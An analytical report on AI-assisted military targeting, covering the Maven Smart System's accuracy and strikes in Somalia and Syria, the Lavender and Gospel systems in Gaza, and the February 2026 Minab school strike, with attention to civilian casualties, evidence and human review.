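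The Maven Smart System grew out of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors revised the software every 90 days. It combines the detections with other intelligence on one map. Manson compares it to Google Earth, with white dots that show an object's coordinates, its elevation and whether it is friendly or hostile. In live video, a yellow box appears around a possible target. The operator can confirm or correct the label, select the target, and compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can also order the attack and watch the result from the same screen. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, used a version that drew on 179 data sources.

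Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Probasco considers that process slow and error-prone, which is plausible because people mistype coordinates. But each transfer also gave someone a reason to look at the target again, and a single screen removes that reason unless the commander adds a check.

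CSIS claims the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is Probasco's finding that about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. The comparison measures efficiency, and the exercises used practice targets, so it can't show how often the smaller team would have chosen the wrong building. Army leaders told Probasco they hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split that work, with one person per target, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

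In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a permanent budget programme. By then Palantir had added language models to it, and US forces were using it in the war with Iran. Later sections cover the language models and the war.

### The published accuracy figures

The figures critics quote most often, 60% for Maven and 84% for soldiers, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Nordot's summary, the task was to identify a tank in various types of imagery, and the software's result fell to 30% in snow. The quoted percentages come without a test date, a number of images or a false-alarm rate. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody can work out what share of Maven's flags were right, as the example of the invented town showed.

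Other figures have appeared before and since. UAS Vision describes the first field trial, held in the Middle East in December 2017 with video from a small ScanEagle drone. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* attributes the trial's 80% figure to the news site Defense One. Manson's book supplied more figures, which reached more readers through a review, *Point, click, destroy*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, gives another figure.

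| Task or setting | Software's accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People, cars and building types in drone video, 2017 | About 60%, then about 80% after little more than a week of updates | UAS Vision |
| First-generation models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny, from The Intercept's account of Manson's book |
| The same models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines | 70%, falling to 30% | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
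| A tank in various imagery, published 2024 | About 60%; 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Nordot, from Bloomberg |
| Desert such as western Iraq, published 2026 | Can fall below 30% | Airwars |

A figure of about 30% appears for snow, desert, jungle and "new terrain", so anyone who quotes it should say which of these they mean. The 60% figures from 2017 and 2024 are results for different tasks, so the match does not show that the software stayed the same. The drop in the Philippines is the most informative result because it has a plausible cause in the change of background, with people walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

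No newer accuracy test of the whole system seems to be public. CSIS writes that performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. Soldiers told Probasco that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Such corrections are a strength of the 90-day cycle, but they depend on someone noticing the problem.

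Software that is less accurate than a soldier can still be worth using. Suppose that Maven finds 60 of every 100 tanks and that analysts recognise 84% of those they look at. Analysts with time for only a tenth of the footage would find about eight tanks in 100 without the software. If they looked only at what it highlighted, they would find about 50, provided that false alarms did not use up their time. The Bloomberg figures are for analysts and software working separately, but a commander needs to compare analysts who have the software with analysts who don't.

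### Somalia before and after December 2017

According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. That date is the dividing line for Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

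| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The shares in the last row amount to about nine of 64 strikes and a little over 30 of 153. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap of that size would still appear by chance roughly one time in four or five.

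Shabibi points out that the larger number of strikes is consistent with a tool meant to find more targets faster, but looser rules could also explain it. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all three changes as other possible causes.

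The rules changed about eight months before Maven, so the new rules already covered the last third of the "before" period. The War Horse's *The surge nobody's talking about*, which also uses Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts use the same criteria, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the "before" period fell outside 2016, presumably nearly all of them in 2017. The pace would then have more than doubled before the software arrived. But the figure of 19 may leave out strikes that the United States never declared, in which case the increase was smaller.

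The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and Hiiraan Online describes how hard it is to determine whose aircraft carried out a strike. Broad criteria catch covert US attacks but may also include attacks by others. The two minimums, 25 and 79, add up to 104 deaths in four years. But Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007 when it counts only reports that Airwars grades as fair or that the US military has confirmed. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, the before-and-after comparison must therefore include some weaker reports. The official figure is hardly more reliable. US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths over the same period, and experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

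The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and this is the largest gap in testing the effect of Maven itself. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged, in an investigation, that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. That strike falls in the "after" period whether or not any algorithm was involved. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

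His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair, and it matters because supporters had promised greater precision. The same data cannot rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, or that harm would have risen as much without it. It is hard to guess even whether Maven increased or reduced harm. Developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so the poor results in unfamiliar terrain may not apply there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes "weren't as high".

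A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. The Pentagon could answer much of the question by matching its strike records to its software logs.

### The strike near Barisha

More is publicly known about an attack in Syria in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the men's vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and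 Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Barakat told NPR, the US public radio network, that he and his friends had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the result. Maven's role became public only seven years after the strike, in Manson's book. Shabibi treats the vehicle that the software detected as the one the helicopters hit. This is consistent with the time and place, but he cites no official confirmation.

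If the account is right, the software may have made no error, because there was a vehicle on the road. Even a perfect vehicle detector would have produced the same yellow box, so the accuracy percentages have no bearing on what happened next. Somebody had to judge that the vehicle was a threat, and that judgment depended on the raid nearby, the darkness, the direction of travel and whatever else the commander knew. Troops on the ground have reason to fear a vehicle that nobody has noticed, and this one could have carried fighters. Inside Story's review of Manson's book says that Maven's developers mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. The detection served that main aim, but it would have helped protect civilians only if someone had used the warning to find out who was in the vehicle.

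A late detection also leaves analysts without the vehicle's history. If they first see a van 300 metres from a raid, they may not know that it came from an olive press. A reviewer would therefore want the video from before the detection, to see whether anyone could have traced the vehicle back, along with the frame the operator saw, its label and score, and the software version. The radio recording matters as much. If the screen showed "vehicle" and the commander heard "enemy vehicle", a person added the judgement that led to the attack, and the reviewer could ask on what grounds.

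The times of the detection, the commander's decision and the first shot would show how long there was to look again. Sensor logs would show whether anyone pointed a second camera at the vehicle in that time and what it recorded. The commander's reasons, written down soon afterwards, should cover the rules of engagement, any reports of approaching fighters, and whether a warning or a roadblock was possible. With these records, a reviewer could tell whether the commander reasonably feared an attack or took a detection box on a screen as proof of hostility. The deaths and a one-word rejection of the claim are consistent with either explanation.

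US reviewers may not look for such material. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. It then tested this finding on a later case, the February 2024 US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify where threats might be. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, during the strikes.

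When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the strike, a CENTCOM spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, because investigators who can't identify the AI-assisted strikes would find no indication either way. Jessica Dorsey, quoted in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, says a state has a responsibility to know.

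The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, may already have part of the remedy. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If targeting staff copied that disclosure into each strike file, CENTCOM could at least identify which strikes had relied on such a product.

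## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Researchers studying US strikes in Somalia have strike counts but little testimony about how operators checked Maven's output. There is much more testimony from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have described anonymously how they used two decision-support systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of their testimony. When Sylvia (2025) reviewed the evidence for the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, the IDF had not given outsiders access to its systems, so they could not test either account against the software.

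### What each system is reported to do

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Much of what the public knows about its use in this war comes from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The reporters spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of them from the air force. The IDF (2024) confirms that it uses the Gospel and describes it as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should research.

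A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that the Gospel is built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of them searches years of satellite images for small changes in farmland that may indicate a buried rocket launcher, and a former military leader said it reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. If a recommendation passes an analyst's vetting, a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a stored list of coordinates. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, the reported output also includes an estimate of likely civilian casualties.

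+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), also produced with Local Call, describes software that uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looks for people with similar characteristics. People familiar with the system told the Post that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number. In a war that displaces most of the population, many civilians often change their address or phone number.

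A Lavender rating identifies a person but not a place to strike. Other software links the person to a family home, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerts a targeting officer when that person enters it. Officers decide whom to track. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

A strike on a suspected junior militant at home therefore depends on at least four claims: that he belongs to an armed group, that the tracked phone is his, that he is at home, and that a certain number of other people are there. Each can be wrong separately, and Lavender's score concerns only the first.

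### The 20-second check

The Lavender investigation is based on the accounts of six intelligence officers who served during the war and had first-hand involvement with AI used to generate targets. The article calls one of them, B., a senior officer. Another, A., worked in a target operations room. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly.

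The officers said that Lavender had been an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% correct. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. Because the armed wings have no women in their ranks, the one remaining check for suspected junior militants was that the target was male, and listening to a voice could be enough to confirm this.

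B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and handled dozens a day. This is one officer's account of his own work, and it covers only the identity check. Someone still had to examine the expected civilian harm afterward, so the figure is not the total time the IDF took to decide on a strike. B. said that officers had at first checked for errors by the software, and that the brief check became the protocol once they found that Lavender was right most of the time.

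The male check can catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person flagged is a woman. A civilian man flagged by mistake always passes, however carefully the officer listens. Suppose Lavender flags 100 people and is wrong about ten. If five of the ten are women, the check removes them, and about 95% of the remaining names are right. If only one is a woman, the figure is 91%.

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Their accounts support the claim that the army relaxed its checks, though they describe more variation. Vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. Two of these people said that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained staff in the Gaza division had sometimes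 attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

These accounts are more useful as corroboration than the Guardian's Lavender article of April 2024, which drew on the same six officers as +972. But most of the Post's sources are anonymous too, so a reader can't rule out that some of them also spoke to +972.

The six officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. But the others date the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, and one recalled that "everyone" it had marked entered the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, officers combined the 20-second check with mass strikes on homes only very briefly. Dated strike records would settle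 this, and the answer could change the number of deaths attributed to the practice by thousands.

### What a 10% error rate counts

Critics often multiply 37,000 by 10% and conclude that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That conclusion assumes that the checkers knew exactly what they were counting and that the sample represented the whole list.

The sampling method was reasonable. Staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90% reflects how rare militants are in the population, unlike the supplier's score in the invented town. Chance is not the main problem either. If the sample contained 300 people and Lavender had identified 270 correctly, the true rate for that list probably lay between 86% and 93%.

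The definition of "correct" is a bigger problem. +972 Magazine describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says the other 10% were not in the Hamas military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers who were not in its military wing. One source asked whether someone counted as an operative if he helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or had left it years earlier.

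Suppose the checkers found 90 of 100 people to be "affiliated", but 15 of those 90 were police officers or rescue workers with no part in the fighting. The same list from the same software would have an error rate of 10% under the broad definition and 25% under a definition limited to the military wing.

The same uncertainty may have entered the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on these examples will tend to give high scores to people who communicate like civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked many of those selections as correct and missed the most important kind of error.

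An accuracy rate for affiliation also leaves out mistakes about who has the phone. B. said that most of the wrong strikes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Lavender may then have rated the Hamas member correctly while the tracking software followed someone else. If the affiliation rating were correct 90% of the time and the phone were with the right person 90% of the time, independently, both would be true 81% of the time.

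Other evidence points to weak data. An internal audit of one language-processing tool found it less accurate than a human officer would have been, two people told the Post, and some of the Arabic software failed to interpret slang. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It drew on interviews, media reports and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, including personal data about Gaza residents.

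Some officers defended the statistical approach. B. said he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in the unit, himself included, had lost someone on 7 October. His argument is serious because grief and anger can distort judgement, but it compares the software with a distressed person deciding alone. The better comparison is with the army's earlier procedure, in which officers cross-checked the evidence about each suspect. The 90% figure was reported without an equivalent figure for that procedure.

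### How the threshold changes the list

Someone must choose a cut-off to turn Lavender's ratings into a list of suspects. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli data-science commander identified as "Col. Yoav" described this step for a targeting tool he did not name: "We rank the results and determine the threshold". +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more targets. At times a broader definition included civil defence workers and police officers.

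Lowering the threshold adds people the software is less certain about, so the list's error rate should rise. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above the first threshold, and 10% of them, or 2,000, are civilians listed by mistake. A lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 40%, or 6,800, are civilians. The list of 37,000 now contains 8,800 mistakes, an error rate of 24%, but an officer who remembers the earlier sample would still put the rate at 10%.

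Israel's own estimates suggest that something of this kind may have happened. If 90% of the 37,000 people listed were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants. +972 Magazine gives the Israeli estimate of Hamas's strength as about 30,000. A list of 37,000 that included all of them would be only 81% correct. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to find, could make up the difference, and the estimate of 30,000 may be too low. But a list of that size with 90% accuracy would still have to include nearly every militant in Gaza, which would be difficult for software that relies on phone habits and other indirect signs.

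Sylvia argues that even with very reliable software, a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), Daniels, a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts, said the required probability of a correct identification might be 95% for a low-value target but as low as 60% for a high-value one. His account is second-hand and does not show that the IDF adopted such a scale. If it did, the scale would mix two legal questions, whether the target has been correctly identified and how much incidental harm is acceptable. A senior commander's importance can justify accepting more incidental harm once the attacker has identified him, but it doesn't make the identification more likely to be correct.

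### Civilian-harm limits and machine-produced volume

A security official told +972 Magazine that before the war, the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. The decision to target every member of the military wing at home, whatever his rank, created the demand for a list of tens of thousands of names. People made that decision and set how many civilians an attack was allowed to kill.

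The officers gave +972 Magazine different figures for this limit. One said up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said 15. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. He said the limit of five made attacks difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The sources said the army several times authorised strikes on senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

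Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The US general Peter Gersten described a similarly low limit in the campaign against Islamic State, usually zero civilian deaths for a low-level commander.

A higher limit allows more attacks as well as deadlier ones. In an invented example, an army has a list of 1,000 suspected junior militants, each at home in a separate house. Three hundred of the houses contain three civilians each, 500 contain ten each, and 200 contain 18 each. The army attacks every house within the limit, and everyone inside dies.

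| Limit on civilian deaths per attack | Houses attacked | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 900 |
| 15 | 800 | 5,900 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9,500 |

When the limit rises fourfold, from five to 20, deaths rise more than tenfold. If a lower Lavender threshold then doubles the list and the new households are similar, the total doubles to 19,000. The death toll depends on both the threshold and the limit, but the officer who lowers the threshold and the general who raises the limit may each consider only their own number.

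Mistakes in the list are a further problem. If 10% of the 1,000 suspects are civilians, and their households are like those of the other suspects, then at a limit of 20 the army kills those 100 men and 950 people around them for no military gain. The strike files would still record the 950 as collateral damage from attacks on militants.

A limit on predicted civilian deaths can also replace the legal assessment. One officer told +972 Magazine that under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every target file with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. A. said that in practice proportionality did not exist. Another source called the junior suspects "garbage targets" because he thought they mattered so little to the fighting.

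The software's share of the overall volume is harder to establish. According to IDF figures in +972 Magazine, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 11-day war of 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the machine produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year. At 100 a day, it would have produced 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of those attacked. The rest must have come from the existing target bank, other sources or a faster version of the software.

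In the first five days, about half of the targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said these were hit to put civil pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Officers had used this category for years, so the Gospel can't explain why such targets made up so much of the early bombing.

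Even the official figure of 12,000 targets is ambiguous. The Post understood an IDF press release to mean that the Gospel had helped bomb 12,000 targets. In a Guardian extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, the IDF said its target administration division, which employs hundreds of people, had identified those targets.

### The IDF's account and the target room

The IDF published its fullest reply in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The reply describes how a trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under the IDF's procedures, a suggestion from the Gospel cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that an entry does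 not establish that someone may be attacked. It requires commanders to assess the military advantage and the civilian harm separately for each strike.

Mimran (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, an article for the legal magazine JUSTICE, writes that proposed targets next go to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise them. Only a military commander can decide to use force. In this account, AI is used only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and lawyers later check both the facts and the legality of an attack. The worked example has a similar arrangement, in which an engineer, a lawyer and a commander each read the same file.

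Mimran has served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser to the head of the IDF's Southern Command, so he knows the institution, but he largely cites the IDF's own statements when describing the current procedure. His article is therefore better evidence of how the IDF designed the process than of what happened in October 2023. To judge the target room, an investigator would need to know how many proposals reached it that month, how many it rejected, and whether strikes on junior suspects went through it.

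He also acknowledges that users may trust the software too much, that they may be unable to see how it works, and that the pace of its suggestions may conflict with the duty to take precautions. He proposes that commanders address these problems by examining the underlying sensor data, the dates of images and the intercepted communications, which he says the IDF already does. But a former senior official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, and wasn't sure that even the staff who wrote them knew. Engineers in a target room can question an algorithm's finding only if the file shows that an algorithm produced it.

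### Where the accounts conflict and how to test them

The two accounts agree on more than the public argument suggests. Both describe software that cross-references intelligence, a human who formally approves the target, and an estimate of civilian harm before the strike. The +972 Magazine sources agreed with the IDF that Hamas places military assets among civilians. A. also agreed that the law permits an attack on a Hamas soldier of any rank, but he objected to the number of civilians the army was willing to kill along with the soldier.

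| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | IDF | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender predict who is a militant? | Yes, with a rating from 1 to 100 | It is a database | Its data fields, training records and past scores |
| Who checked junior suspects? | For a time, an officer who confirmed only that the target was male | An analyst, independently, for every target | Times of opening and approval, sources consulted, share rejected |
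| How did the army assess civilian harm? | By fixed limits for whole classes of target | Individually for each strike | The orders in force each week, and the reasons in each strike file |

On the first question, the officers have the stronger case. In a reply printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in his lecture a year earlier, Col. Yoav described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. The IDF could answer that this was a different tool, or that a ranking by likeness is not a prediction. Calling Lavender a database does not settle the matter, since a database can store scores.

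The IDF's description of the Gospel has changed as well. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine reported. By June 2024 the IDF was saying its tools could not generate targets on their own. The later wording may correct loose publicity, but the idea that the system produces targets came from the IDF, not from journalists.

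The second and third disputes are harder to judge because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if the written procedure stayed in force while commanders under pressure let staff skip parts of it. The reported cut from two pieces of corroborating intelligence to one is easier to test, because somebody must have issued an order or changed a form. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available reports that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully verify those reports without access to the systems.

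An investigator with that access could begin by repeating the army's sample. Staff would draw several hundred people from each band of Lavender scores. Reviewers who couldn't see the scores would then apply the legal definition of a lawful target to each person, using only what analysts could have known at the time. This would give an error rate for every threshold the army used. A second sample, from the homes the army bombed, would show how often the man Lavender had marked was inside.

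## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Military investigators can read logs and strike files of the kind that the IDF has kept from outside researchers. US investigators have read such records for the missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. By late October the Pentagon had published no findings, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay them further.

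Most of what outsiders know about the errors therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the New York Times, CNN, Bloomberg and the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation is the most detailed, and its findings also appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some of the sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. More than two dozen others explained targeting procedures or gave background, so the number who described the inquiry itself is unknown and may be small.

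### The morning of the attack

The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to that base. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families.

Saturday, 28 February, was a school day in Iran. The Associated Press reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, teachers called parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school, according to a legal analysis in Just Security.

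Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security counts three missiles on the compound. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings there but could not verify how many munitions hit the school. These figures may all be right, because the compound was larger than the school.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The best documented comes from Airwars, which spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the toll from a UN fact-finding mission, and *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the one from Minab's general prosecutor. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News)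 cites Amnesty International's toll, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) cites Iranian state media's. *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* (Gizmodo), published in March, gives a higher estimate than most later counts.

| Origin of the count | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 named | Associated Press |
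| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian state media, as a total | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, children and adults | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
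| US press, March | At least 175 | Most | Gizmodo |

The Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's total death toll, whereas CNN gives it as the number of children killed and adds 14 adults. Airwars could name 123 of the children, all aged 13 or younger. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school. The exact death toll may never be known, because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable and Iran's government restricted independent reporting.

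### A correction in the wrong database

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as parts of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. Bloomberg dates the finished walls and entrances to about 2017. Images from the following year show painted walls, a football pitch, assembly areas and markings for children's games, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings.

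In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital system. That system was not linked to the main intelligence database used for targeting, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the main database, according to the Zee News article *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Planners preparing targets in February 2026 worked from the old entry.

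In the worked example, the database entry for the invented headquarters was 14 months out of date. At Minab, the entry had been wrong for about a decade, and part of the US intelligence community had had evidence of the error for almost seven years. The analyst's note could have prevented the strike only if someone had copied it into the main database, or if the targeting software had searched both systems.

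Reuters found that the school had a "vivid website and yearslong online presence", according to an encyclopedia article copied on doc.surf. The same article cites Minab's mayor as saying that all military personnel left the compound about 15 years before the attack. CNN and the Associated Press, however, describe a working base next to the school. If the mayor is right, the other buildings were also targets because of an old entry.

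The proposed target passed through several human reviews. The New Indian Express lists intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who develop targets), legal advisers and commanders as the reviewers. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If the reviewers all relied on the same database label, their reviews were not independent checks on it.

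### How the four news accounts differ

The accounts agree that old intelligence contributed to the strike, but they emphasise different failures. The New York Times, as quoted in Futurism, reported in March that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The same day, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry's first findings pointed to a US strike. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report of 7 July, which blames senior commanders.

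| News organisation | Main failure it reports | Age of the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Officers used outdated data for the coordinates | Imagery about seven years old |
| CNN | Commanders set aside warnings that target records needed checking | Much of it more than ten years old |
| Associated Press | An analyst's identification of the school did not reach target developers | Identification made up to seven years earlier |
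| Bloomberg | An unlinked note, a rushed process, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Changes visible by about 2017 and noted in 2019 |

Published accounts differ on what the analyst knew. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said an analyst had identified the building as a school, while Bloomberg's sources described remarks about modifications to the site. The difference matters because a note identifying a school should stop an attack on the building, whereas a note about a new wall should prompt another look. The accounts do not include the note's text.

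NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials used seven-year-old images which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from early 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed the football pitch. The military's image may have been older than reported, or too coarse or narrowly framed to show what the building was. An analyst may also have looked at the school and failed to recognise it. An investigator could settle this by checking the date and resolution of the image in the target file.

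The most serious claim about what commanders knew comes from three CNN sources, who said senior commanders approved strikes despite alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that some Iranian records needed re-checking. Two said the reason was "expediency". Aydogan reports that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and had left many fixed sites largely unverified.

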